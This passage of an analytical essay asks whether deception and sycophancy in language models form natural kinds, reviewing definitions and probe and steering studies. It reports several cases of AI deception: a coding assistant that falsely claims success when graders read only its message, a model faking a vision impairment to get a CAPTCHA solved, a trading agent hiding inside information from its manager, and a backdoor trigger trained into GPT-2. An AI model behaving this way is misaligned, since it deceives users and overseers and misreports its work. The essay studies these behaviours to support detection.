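Weiskopf and Machery agree on most of the facts, and Taylor argues that HPC theory can't settle their remaining disagreement. The theory requires members of a kind to share many properties but sets no threshold for how many. It also doesn't specify how finely to describe those properties or, as Craver pointed out, the mechanisms behind them. Taylor concludes that HPC theory explains well what natural kinds are in general but is "a bad cookie cutter" because it doesn't reliably separate kinds from other groups.

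He instead asks whether the properties that members share support successful predictions. His test case is an experiment on lambs. Psychologists who think all emotions involve appraising a situation study emotion in lambs because they expect animals to react to what they appraise. But the predictions they test are narrower. A sudden event should make a lamb startle and its heart beat faster, and a new object should make the lamb look towards it while its heart rate varies. Most of the predictions therefore come from these specific categories rather than from the general category of emotion.

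Taylor finds the same pattern in a model of how people combine concepts. The model assumes that concepts of every type can combine. But to predict that people will think of a pet bird as small and caged, it has to refer to exemplars, because people get these features from pet birds they remember, not from what is typical of pets or birds in general. Taylor concludes that "emotion" and "concept" have some predictive success, but that nothing in psychology determines whether they have enough to count as natural kinds. He therefore considers it indeterminate whether either is a natural kind, though future research could change this. He adds that this prevents either side from appealing to natural kinds to argue for dropping or keeping the words.

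A critic could accept everything Taylor reports about lambs and still reject this conclusion, because it depends on his claim that a category's role in successful science is part of what makes it a kind. On a more traditional view, gold was a kind before there were any chemists, and successful prediction is only evidence that a category is a kind. Modest success would then show that psychologists don't yet know whether emotion is a kind, not that there is no answer.

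### The same test for deception

Deception in language models now resembles Taylor's two cases. The general category gives developers a reason to look for misleading behaviour in many settings, but they test for narrower categories, such as claims about checks the model never ran or failure to mention a missing tool. The general category has had some predictive success, since OpenAI's two measures of deception improved together in GPT-6 Astra. It has also failed to predict some results, since GPT-6.2 Astra left out known obstacles more often while most other scores held steady. By Taylor's method, it is currently indeterminate whether deception is a natural kind in these models.

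The vagueness about numbers matters less for language models than for emotions, because researchers can measure how well a finding carries over. Suppose a probe trained on false coding reports reaches an AUC of 0.75 on false summaries of contracts. HPC theory doesn't settle whether this makes deception a kind, but the probe could still help a developer decide which summaries a person should check first, though its AUC is too low to justify leaving the others unchecked.

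The problem of detail is harder to avoid, as the coding assistant's two routes to a false report showed. The right level of detail depends on the developer's purpose. She can catch false reports with a coarse description, but she needs a finer one to train the assistant to stop making them.

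## What counts as deception

Researchers must decide which cases count as deception before they can measure how far findings about it carry over from one case to another. With people, this is usually easy. A con artist who sells a bridge knows that he doesn't own it, wants the buyer to think he does, and succeeds. A chatbot can give a buyer the same false belief without having any beliefs or wishes about bridges, so it may count as deceptive under one definition but not another, even when both definitions cover the con artist.

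### Five definitions

1. Lying is asserting something one believes to be false.
2. Intentional deception is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.
3. Functional deception is behaviour that misleads and has misleading as its function.
4. Strategic deception is choosing to mislead someone because one represents that their false belief would advance one's objective.
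5. A misleading outcome occurs when outputs systematically create or maintain false beliefs in the people who receive them.

The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to intend the other person to believe the statement. Fallis (2010) notes in *Lying and Deception* that several philosophers now reject this condition. Suppose a frightened witness denies that the defendant was at the scene, knowing that nobody in court will believe it. The witness seems to be lying but isn't trying to fool anyone.

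A lie can also turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards find him. A lie detector that only compared statements with the facts would miss this lie.

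Some philosophers think a speaker can lie without believing that the statement is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. On this view, a salesman lies if he assures a customer that a car's brakes work when he has no idea whether they do. This broader definition matters for language models because they may produce confident claims without representing them as either true or false.

Intentional deception requires success, since nobody is deceived by a trick that fails. It can happen without a statement, as when a homeowner deceives a thief by packing a suitcase as if for a holiday.

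Philosophers disagree about whether deception includes withholding information. Someone who hides a newspaper to stop a friend from learning about an earthquake leaves the friend ignorant, but not mistaken. OpenAI's search test, which counts failures to mention a missing tool, raises the same question. The model's silence allows a false belief to continue if users assume that it searched the web, but only leaves them uninformed if they have no view. The test therefore measures deception only if deception is defined to include some omissions.

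Philosophers such as Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte developed functional definitions of deception partly to cover animals and plants. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The females need no idea of what the males believe. The flashes have the function of misleading males because doing so fed earlier females, which helped the behaviour persist. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the alarm also misleads others, but this isn't functional deception, because alarm calls didn't evolve to mislead. An act can also get its function from a person who chooses it for its effect, so functional deception includes intentional deception.

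The definitions of strategic deception and misleading outcomes come from research on AI. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an output strategic only when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance that objective, and selects the output for that reason. It also requires that a strategic deceiver be able to represent what others believe and how those beliefs might change. For deception in general, it uses only the outcome definition.

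### Seven hard cases

In the table, assume that each behaviour is common and that it usually fools its audience, except in the role-play.

| Case | Lying | Intentional deception | Functional deception | Strategic deception | Misleading outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large poker bet on a weak hand | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An insect that looks like a twig | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, if predators have beliefs |
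| A true but misleading answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A citation that a model invents | Depends on what the model believes | Not without an intention | Depends on why training favoured it | Not without an objective | Yes |
| A model's flattering agreement | Depends on what the model believes | Not without an intention | Depends on why training favoured it | Usually not | Yes |
| Role-play that a user requests | No | No | No | No | No |
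| A model trained always to state one falsehood | Depends on what the model believes | Perhaps by the developer | Depends on the developer's purpose | Perhaps by the developer | Yes |

The poker player isn't lying, because a bet isn't an assertion. Spoken bluffs are harder to classify. Suppose two cynical negotiators each say "that is the highest I can go", and each knows that the other doesn't mean it. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that a liar must vouch for the truth of a statement, so he doesn't count these as lies. Roy Sorensen counts them as lies because he thinks a person can lie even when everyone knows the statement is false.

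In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a misleading truth, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. Most definitions of lying exclude her answer, but she deceives John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. A test that checks each of a model's sentences against the facts would not detect this kind of deception.

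The definitions differ most on the invented citation. Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a language model made up. The lawyers believed the cases were real, so the model deceived them under the outcome definition. If the model only produced text in the usual form of a citation, it had no intention to mislead and perhaps no belief about whether the case existed. It would then be lying only under the broader definition that covers the careless salesman, and only if it can make assertions at all.

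If the model produced the invented citation only by imitation, misleading people would be a side effect, as with the coding assistant's false claims of success. The citation is functional deception if training favoured it because it fooled people, for instance because human raters mistook invented citations for real ones and gave those answers higher scores.

Flattering agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, is a harder case for the functional definition. Raters may reward a model for agreeing with them whether they are right or wrong. Training then favours pleasing the rater, and maintaining false beliefs is a side effect when the rater is wrong. But praise may please people only while they think it is sincere, in which case misleading them about its sincerity could be part of how the model earns the reward. A developer could investigate this by telling some raters that the model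 agrees with everyone and checking whether they still score its agreement highly.

All five definitions exclude the role-play. A user who asks a model to play a pirate doesn't come to believe that the model has buried treasure. Experimenters who label every false sentence a lie would still include the role-play, and might then train a probe that detects fiction.

Suppose a developer trains a model to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the model still represents Canberra as the capital and uses that information in other answers, its statement resembles a lie. If training replaced that information, the statement is closer to an honest mistake. The statement is functional deception if the developer wanted to fool users, because its function is then to mislead, but not if the developer wanted a test case for lie detectors.

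The definitions of intentional and strategic deception cover nearly the same cases. The main difference is that the strategic definition breaks intention into parts that researchers could look for separately.

### A taxonomy of misleading outputs

Shi and colleagues put many of these cases into one scheme. They ask what the output misleads people about, which they call the object of deception, and list seven objects:

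- facts about the world
- the model's confidence and uncertainty
- the reasoning behind an answer
- the sources of information
- the model's capabilities
- its promises about future actions
- its goals

One taxonomy classifies deception by its object, meaning what the model misleads people about, and by three mechanisms. Fabrication produces false content, omission leaves out relevant truths, and pragmatic distortion misleads with statements that are technically true. When the object is sources, for example, a model can invent a citation (fabrication), fail to say that it generated a passage rather than retrieving it (omission), or cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support (pragmatic distortion).

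The scheme also separates behavioural deception, which arises as a side effect of training, from strategic deception. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model might lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It might have the evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it might make the claim because the user's false belief would serve an objective, such as keeping the user engaged. The first two cases are behavioural and the third is strategic, although the claim is the same in all three. The scheme classes deception about promises and goals only as strategic, because Shi and colleagues think that misleading people about them requires a goal.

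The scheme helps find gaps in testing. Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks, or standard tests for models. All 50 tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. About three-quarters concerned deception of users, and far fewer concerned deception of evaluators or of the training process. A developer whose model does well on these benchmarks has therefore learned little about whether it misleads people with true statements.

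The cells of the scheme share a false belief in the recipient, though some cases may not involve one. A model that doesn't disclose its uncertainty, for example, may leave a user ignorant rather than mistaken. The definition also requires outputs that mislead systematically, but one of the strategic examples is a single episode in which GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

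Whether a model's output deceives anyone also depends on the audience. If lawyers learned to check every citation before believing it, a model that invented as many citations as before would stop deceiving them, although the model had not changed. A category whose membership can change in this way is unlikely to correspond to a shared mechanism inside models.

The behavioural cases may have more in common. Shi and colleagues attribute invented citations, sycophancy and false explanations of reasoning to training that rewarded answers for looking right. This could be a common cause, though a coarsely described one, and it wouldn't cover strategic cases. They expect behavioural deception to need better training signals and calibration, and strategic deception to need limits on a model's objectives and its awareness of its situation. If they are right, deception as a whole fails the carry-over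 test for remedies, which may be what developers care about most. This doesn't count against the scheme as a guide to testing, since they describe their aim as "operational, not philosophical".

### What a definition requires of the model

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that, on the traditional definitions, deception requires intentions, and lying requires beliefs and assertions. Whether any language model has these is highly controversial. One response is to weaken the definitions so that they mention only outputs and effects. But researchers who hope to detect deception from a model's activations need a definition that depends on its internal states. The other response is to look for states that play the role in a model that beliefs or intentions play in a person.

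Researchers first looked for beliefs in models using probes. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that carrying information isn't enough, because a state counts as a belief only if it causes behaviour that fits its content. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to decide anything. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief that a model can meet to different degrees. If belief comes in degrees, lying probably does too, and some outputs will be borderline lies.

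A probe can also detect a claim that a model represents without detecting whether the model believes it. A model that processes the sentence "the house is on fire" might represent this as true, as something the user thinks, or as something a character in a story says. Only the first would be a belief that the house is on fire. A lie detector that confused the model's beliefs with the user's could classify a correct answer as a lie because the answer contradicted the user's opinion.

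If asserting a claim means vouching for its truth, as Carson holds, it is unclear who vouches for a chatbot's answer when the company displays a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Someone who thinks models can't assert anything must conclude that they can't lie, but could still accept that they deceive, because deception doesn't require assertion.

Researchers can look for intention by varying whether misleading someone would benefit the system. Suppose a coding assistant falsely reports success when a grader will read only its message, but reports failure when the grader will also read the log. This fits the strategic definition, since the assistant misleads only where misleading would work. But it could also be a habit, if training reinforced false reports only when nobody read the log. Researchers could test this by giving the assistant an incentive it didn't meet in training.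 If it adjusted correctly, a simple habit would be a less likely explanation. Some philosophers would still deny that this amounts to intention. Whether it does depends partly on how descriptions of a system's goals relate to descriptions of its algorithm.

Functional deception requires neither belief nor intention, but identifying it requires evidence about training. A developer, though usually not an outsider, could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with graders who read only the final messages for one copy and graders who check the logs for the other. If false reports became common only in the first copy, that would be good evidence that training favoured them because they fooled graders.

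The demanding definitions also make it hard to collect examples. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that testing a detector of strategic deception requires cases researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. The outcome definition would make labelling easier, but a detector that did well on those labels might only be good at finding mistakes.

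### Which versions could be kinds

Strategic deception is the best candidate for a natural kind. Its definition requires an objective, a representation of what someone else believes, and a choice based on both. Together these would explain many other properties. A strategic deceiver should mislead more when doing so serves its objective, stop when its audience already knows the truth, and switch from false statements to misleading true ones if someone starts checking its claims. If these properties occurred together in models, they would form a cluster with a common cause, as Boyd's theory requires. Different models might still implement the process differently, and a remedy for one might fail on another.

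Intentional deception has a similar claim to being a natural kind once we include failed attempts. If a scammer sends the same email to two people and only one believes it, the scammer has deceived only that person, but nothing about the scammer differs between the two cases. Attempted deception is therefore a better category than successful deception for studying the deceiver.

Lying is a less certain candidate for a natural kind. All lies involve a mismatch between what a speaker believes and what they assert, but people lie out of greed, fear and kindness, and findings about lies told for one motive may not apply to the others. The mismatch could still have a common basis. If a model had a single representation of what is true, and all its lies involved overriding it, a method for detecting one type of lie might detect the rest. Researchers have started to test this on models.

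Functional deception is a functional kind, since fireflies, stick insects and card players mislead in very different ways. Misleading signals also tend to lose their effect as they become more common relative to honest ones, a generalisation that goes beyond the definition of functional deception. If most flashes came from predators, males that ignored flashes would be more likely to survive. If stick insects outnumbered twigs, birds would do well to peck at anything that looked like a twig. Poker players soon call the bets of someone who bluffs on every hand. The same should apply to a model's false reports, provided users find out about them and can respond. But this generalisation is about signals and their audiences, so it gives no reason to expect a probe trained on one deceptive model to work on another.

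"Misleading outcome" is only a label. A company can use it to count how often its product leaves people with false beliefs, and it may be all a court needs. But it covers both invented citations and schemes to fool evaluators, and a developer who stopped the schemes would have no reason to expect the invented citations to stop too.

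## Whether deception and sycophancy each have one representation in language models

If a model's activations contained one direction that tracked every kind of deception, a developer could train a probe on lies that are easy to collect, such as those the model tells on request, and use it to catch lies she has never seen. Researchers have looked for such a direction mostly by testing whether probes transfer from one type of deception to another, and sometimes by steering. Their results conflict, partly because they count different things as deception.

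### Sixteen probes for sixteen kinds of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for a single probe that would work everywhere and didn't find one. They fed statements of fact into the model Gemma 2 9B as though the model had written them. The system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) told the model to pretend to be honest half the time and deceptive the other half. They trained a probe to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received. The researchers ignored the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

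This gave them a baseline probe. They then wrote a pair of prompts for each of 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair. They tested the probes on ten datasets of more realistic deception. The baseline's mean AUC was 0.689. The best single probe, which they picked using a small separate sample, reached 0.721. When they picked the best of the 16 probes for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797.

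The last figure exaggerates the benefit of matching probes to lies, because the researchers picked each probe after seeing how all 16 had performed. If 16 equally good probes had a true AUC of 0.70, and luck in the choice of test examples typically moved a measured AUC by 0.03, the highest of the 16 measurements would average about 0.75. Natarajan and colleagues call 0.797 a ceiling, but they think a developer could reach it by knowing in advance which type of deception to look for.

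Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and picked the probe that did best on one half. The same probe also came first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance, so some of the differences between probes are real. The researchers also generated new examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. If each kind had its own representation, the bluffing probe should do best on bluffs and the forgery probe on forgeries. But the matching probe ranked in the top three in only 8 of the 16 cases, against about three expected by chance. Six of the probes, including those for white lies, evasion and forgery, gave such similar scores (an average correlation of 0.85) that they were probably detecting much the same thing. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly capture a shared signal of deceptive intent. The results are evidence against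 a single best probe, but many kinds of deception could still have an element in common.

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect the intention to deceive, whatever the topic. A simpler explanation is that the honest and deceptive examples differed only in their prompts, so the prompts were bound to determine what the probes learned. The baseline probe clearly responds to more than deception, since it flagged as deceptive a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company.

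### Lies in five languages

Transfer was much better in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a study of small models. Nyoma got most of the lies from a fiction game, by prompting the model to stay in character and give a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly.

Different models have activations of different lengths, so a probe trained on one can't be applied directly to another. Nyoma therefore converted each activation into a list of 48 numbers, its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on one of three model families had a mean AUC of 0.933 on the other two. When the type of lie also changed, from the fiction game to a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false, the mean was 0.821. Within one model, a probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish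 and German.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the others, so a probe could have relied on length. To test this, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. The result across languages didn't change. Transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 models also remained high, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, so Nyoma can't tell whether the original result depended on length or the padding spoiled the test.

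Padding makes the prompts equal in length but not in content. In all these tests, the model lied because a prompt had asked it to play a game that required lying. A probe that detected such requests would work just as well in five languages, but it would miss a coding assistant that misreports its work without being asked to.

Another of Nyoma's experiments comes closer to isolating deception. Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2, a small, old model, to answer correctly unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, and trained another copy to always answer wrongly. Only the first copy had learned the right answers, so only its wrong answers contradicted what it had learned. Nyoma measured how much of the pattern of activations remained after removing its eight main directions. This remainder was more than twice as large in the first copy, which suggests that contradicting stored knowledge affects activations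 in a way that ordinary error doesn't. However, only the first copy's prompts contained the trigger, which may account for some of the difference.

Nyoma also tried steering with the direction. Adding it to honest replies produced a plausible lie in none of eight cases, and subtracting it from lies restored the truth in none of eight. The direction meets Freiesleben's condition about activity, but Nyoma found no sign that it helps produce lies.

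### What the probes respond to

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found direct evidence that a probe can detect an instruction to lie rather than a lie. Kumar asked four sizes of Gemma 3 factual questions, using system prompts that told the models to answer either truthfully or with deliberate falsehoods. Probes separated the two conditions almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.998. But the models often answered correctly when told to lie, possibly in 29 to 41 per cent of the examples labelled deceptive. In the two sizes Kumar checked, the probes flagged these correct answers as reliably as the real lies. The probes may have detected an intention to lie that the model failed to carry out, or only the prompt.

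The probes were also sensitive to style. When Kumar told the models to answer like a pirate, in slang or in six other styles, the mean AUC in the largest model fell to 0.485, no better than guessing. A new probe, trained on ordinary replies and four of the styles, averaged 0.983 on the other four. But the new probe also used a different layer, where a probe trained only on ordinary replies already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the recovery therefore came from something other than the varied training data, perhaps the choice of layer. This weakens Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data caused the drop.

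Kumar also claims to have rejected the hypothesis that deception lies along one direction, because a probe restricted to the direction along which the activations vary most scored only 0.61 to 0.80. This doesn't follow, because that direction may have little to do with deception, and an ordinary linear probe, which also uses only one direction, scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

Kumar's test of transfer is better evidence for division. In the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUC of 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise state. Kumar also retrained the probes at a layer better suited to the new task, in case the original layer was the problem, but this didn't help on average. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found something similar in a Mistral model. A probe had an AUC of 0.84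 when the model followed instructions to lie about itself, for instance about whether it was human, but 0.13 when it denied having hazardous knowledge that it had. The five other kinds of probe they tried at the same layer scored at most 0.19 on these denials. Yet a probe trained on half of the denials, using activations from a follow-up question, reached 0.95 on the other half.

An AUC of 0.13 is far below the 0.5 of random guessing. The probe ranked the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in 87 per cent of pairs. This can happen even if all lies have something in common. Suppose every lie raises the first entry of an activation by 1, while the second entry tracks the length of the reply. In the training set, lies are long and sit at (1, 3), while honest replies sit at (0, 0). The difference between the averages gives a probe that adds the first entry to three times the second.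 In the test set, lies are short and sit at (1, −1), while honest replies are still at (0, 0). Each lie now scores 1 − 3 = −2 and each honest reply scores 0, so the AUC is 0. A probe that used only the first entry would have an AUC of 1 on both sets.

Poor transfer between two types of lie therefore doesn't show that they have separate causes. In Moustafa and colleagues' data, a model that denies hazardous knowledge may sound cautious, and a probe trained on bold falsehoods could classify the denials as honest because of their tone. To check this, a researcher would have to match the honest and deceptive replies for tone and test the probe again. Good transfer doesn't prove a single cause either, since both sets of lies may share an instruction or a style. A perfect score on a mixture of lies is also insufficient evidence of a single cause, as the earlier example with three types of lie at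 right angles showed.

### Lies that nobody requested

Developers worry most about deception that nobody asked for, so the most useful comparison is between lies a model is told to tell and lies it tells without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive. Others only described a situation with an incentive to mislead, and a second model classified the reply as honest, a fabrication or an omission.

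The directions for requested and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance, so they share a component but mostly differ. A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected requested deception almost perfectly (AUC 0.999), while training on requested deception and testing on spontaneous deception gave an AUC of at most 0.918. Requested deception is therefore the less useful source of training data, although it is more convenient and would still give a developer some help.

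When Luikham trained probes to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, those trained on requested deception recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications. So the broad category carried over from requested to spontaneous deception better than its subtypes did. Anyone who thinks that dividing a category makes it more projectible would not expect this. The subtype probes may have learned how the instructions described each kind of deception.

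Steering gives some evidence that requested and spontaneous fabrication share a cause. When Luikham added the direction for requested fabrication to the model's activations in the spontaneous scenarios, the average fabrication score rose from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it made about 97 per cent of the replies that had contained fabrications honest, compared with 35 per cent for random directions. Few replies contained fabrications to begin with, and the 35 per cent figure suggests that many of these lies were easy to disrupt. Still, something involved in lying on request also affects spontaneous lies, at least in this model.

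Deception was easiest to detect and easiest to steer at different positions in the text. Directions from the end of the prompt, before the reply begins, worked best for steering. But a probe for spontaneous deception at that point had an AUC of only about 0.60, because the model's activations there gave little sign of whether it would deceive. A researcher who chose a position by probe performance alone would have missed the best one for steering.

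### Deceptive output without the expected mechanism

All of these experiments need examples that someone has labelled deceptive, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how misleading such labels can be. Shkolnikov asked two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten, and their answers changed when the question was repeated. The models had made no choice, although the same behaviour in a person would look like lying about one. The text before the question was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state each time, and that state could not have fixed a different number in different runs. When the prompt stated a secret choice, the models gave about 99.9 per cent of their probability to the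 right answer.

A second experiment concerned random sampling. Software usually draws each fragment of a reply at random according to the model's probabilities, often after excluding the least likely fragments. Shkolnikov showed the models a log and asked a yes-or-no question about it. In cases where the software had not excluded the false answer, about one answer in five was false. Some of these false answers came up even though the model gave the true answer a higher probability, so they were misleading only because of the random draw. They may have nothing in common with strategic lies that a probe could be trained to find.

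Other results do support a mechanism specific to deception. Shkolnikov adapted a scenario in which a trading program acts on inside information and then reports to its manager. Gemma and Qwen both favoured concealing the source more when the manager didn't already know it, by 33 and 13 percentage points respectively, as we would expect from the definition of strategic deception. However, the effect depended heavily on how the questions were worded. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when they were phrased positively, but 8 and 1 when they were phrased negatively.

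It is also unclear how much of the strategy came from the models. When they already had a goal and a reason to conceal, telling them how to mislead the manager increased concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiments show real influences on a model's preference for concealment, but don't show that the goal behind it is the model's own.

### Agreement and praise

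Sycophancy covers at least two things that people dislike in chatbots: agreeing with users who are wrong and praising users too much. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether these share a representation. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. They also studied genuine agreement, in which the model agrees with a user who is right.

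The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to the directions for both kinds of agreement in every layer, with cosines below 0.2. Steering also separated them. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 17 percentage points across layers, and the rate of the most affected other behaviour by about 1 point. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering that changed the rate of praise by 39 points also changed the rate of another behaviour by 8. The researchers had inserted the praise into the replies and had no realistic benchmark for it, so the finding may not hold for praise that a model produces unprompted.

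Earlier researchers had successfully steered "sycophancy" as a single behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction averaged over a mixture of behaviours overlaps with the direction for each, so steering along it can change all of them. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a broad label like "sycophancy" has a single representation.

Their results for the two kinds of agreement are harder to interpret. In early layers the directions almost coincided (cosine 0.99), but by layer 25 they were nearly at right angles (0.07), before partly realigning in later layers. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. But a model could produce this pattern with one representation of agreement and another of truth. Let the first entry of an activation be 1 for agreeing and −1 for disagreeing, and the second be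 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. Equal numbers of four kinds of reply then sit at:

- (1, 1) for genuine agreement
- (1, −1) for sycophantic agreement
- (−1, 1) for correct disagreement
- (−1, −1) for mistaken disagreement

Subtracting the average of the other three from sycophantic agreement gives (4/3, −4/3), and the same calculation for genuine agreement gives (4/3, 4/3). The cosine between these directions is 0, even though both have the same agreement component, 4/3. In early layers, where the model may not yet represent truth, the second entries would be 0 and the directions would coincide. Steering could also separate the behaviours, because adding (4/3, −4/3) pushes a correct disagreement towards sycophancy but leaves a genuine agreement on the agreeing side. Two directions at right angles can therefore still share a component, and a researcher has to test for it by finding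 and altering the suspected component.

### Agreeing about facts and about opinions

Sycophantic agreement may have a single representation in some models but not in others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in to a user on a matter of fact with giving in on a matter of opinion. In each conversation, the model first corrected the user or stayed neutral, and the user then pushed back. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for the two behaviours had a cosine of 0.84, and probes transferred well between them, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.91. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11 and the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.61.

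Baez and colleagues borrowed their standard from cognitive science, where the best evidence that two processes are distinct is a double dissociation, meaning that either can be damaged while the other stays intact. The results for Llama came close to this standard but did not meet it, because steering with the direction for the other kind of sycophancy still changed the rate by 11 and 19 points, compared with 22 and 59 for the matching direction. Distinguishing the two kinds had a modest practical benefit. With one combined direction, the researchers could reduce sycophancy about opinions to 14 per cent before the replies became unusable, and with two directions they reached 7 per cent.

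In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues for more unity, including between sycophancy and lying. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve models twice, by how strongly they responded to a user's wrong claim and to a false statement with no user involved. The two rankings shared a median of 67 per cent of their top heads. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the rate at which the model agreed with mistaken users rose from 28 to 81 per cent, but its accuracy in judging statements hardly changed. Pandey infers that sycophantic models register the user's error and agree anyway.

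If that is right, some sycophancy resembles lying, because the model represents the truth and states something else. But what Pandey calls factual lying is mostly processing false statements, which isn't lying. Lies the model tells on request are a more relevant comparison, and their overlap with sycophancy was usually smaller. In Gemma-2-2B it was 5.5 times chance, within the range Pandey found for unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic. However, a finer analysis of the connections between heads showed nearly the same pattern for all three tasks in that model and in Phi-4, so the tasks probably share some mechanism, which may detect falsehood rather than produce it.

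Pandey also found that agreement about opinions used many of the same heads but was represented along a nearly perpendicular direction, with cosines below 0.14, so behaviors can share heads without sharing a direction. These low cosines seem to contradict the cosine of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B, possibly because Baez and colleagues took their activations after the model had either given in or held firm. Their direction might therefore represent a change of position, which both kinds of sycophancy involved. Pandey took activations before the reply, when no such change had happened.

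### How deception and sycophancy do on the four tests

Deception is a poor candidate for a natural kind if it includes every misleading output, because those outputs share few properties. An error caused by random sampling and a deliberate concealment have little in common beyond their effect on the reader. Lies that contradict something the model represents as true are a better candidate, since they may share an internal pattern, but researchers have shown such a pattern mainly for lies the model was asked to tell.

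Findings about deception carry over in some cases and reverse in others. A probe trained on spontaneous lies should catch many requested ones in models like Llama-3.1-70B, but developers can't assume that a probe will work on a new type of lie without testing it. Luikham's steering results make it plausible that requested and spontaneous fabrication partly share a cause, but there is no comparable evidence for deception as a whole. What counts as deception also depends on the investigator's interests. Someone protecting users would count a false answer that came from random sampling, while someone looking for strategic behaviour would not.

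No one has demonstrated a single representation of deception as a whole, and I conclude that deception isn't a natural kind on Boyd's theory as things stand. Knowingly saying something false, and concealing information because the listener lacks it, are better candidates. The evidence doesn't yet show whether these two are one kind or two.

The case for splitting sycophancy is stronger. Sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement share few known properties inside a model, and a developer who reduces one has no reason to expect the other to fall. They could still have a common cause in training, if human raters reward both. Studying activations can't show whether they do, but a developer could train copies of a model with raters who reward only agreement and see whether praise increases too. What counts as sycophantic praise also depends on people's interests, since they disagree about how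 much praise is excessive.

Sycophancy therefore fails the carry-over test as a general category, though it is still a convenient name for behaviours that sacrifice honesty to please users. Sycophantic agreement may be one kind in some models and two in others, so a developer who wants to know whether a fix for agreement about facts will also work for agreement about opinions has to test it on her own model.

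## Harm categories as products of rules

An institutional kind is a category whose membership people fix by rules or decisions, such as legal marriage or checkmate. The requests that OpenAI's chatbot must refuse are an institutional kind, because OpenAI writes the rules that determine which requests count. By contrast, nobody can settle whether praise and agreement are one thing inside a chatbot by making a rule.

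A harm category might be a natural kind even though people can change the rules that define it whenever they like. People also invented money, and economists have discovered things about money that nobody decided.

### How a rule creates a category

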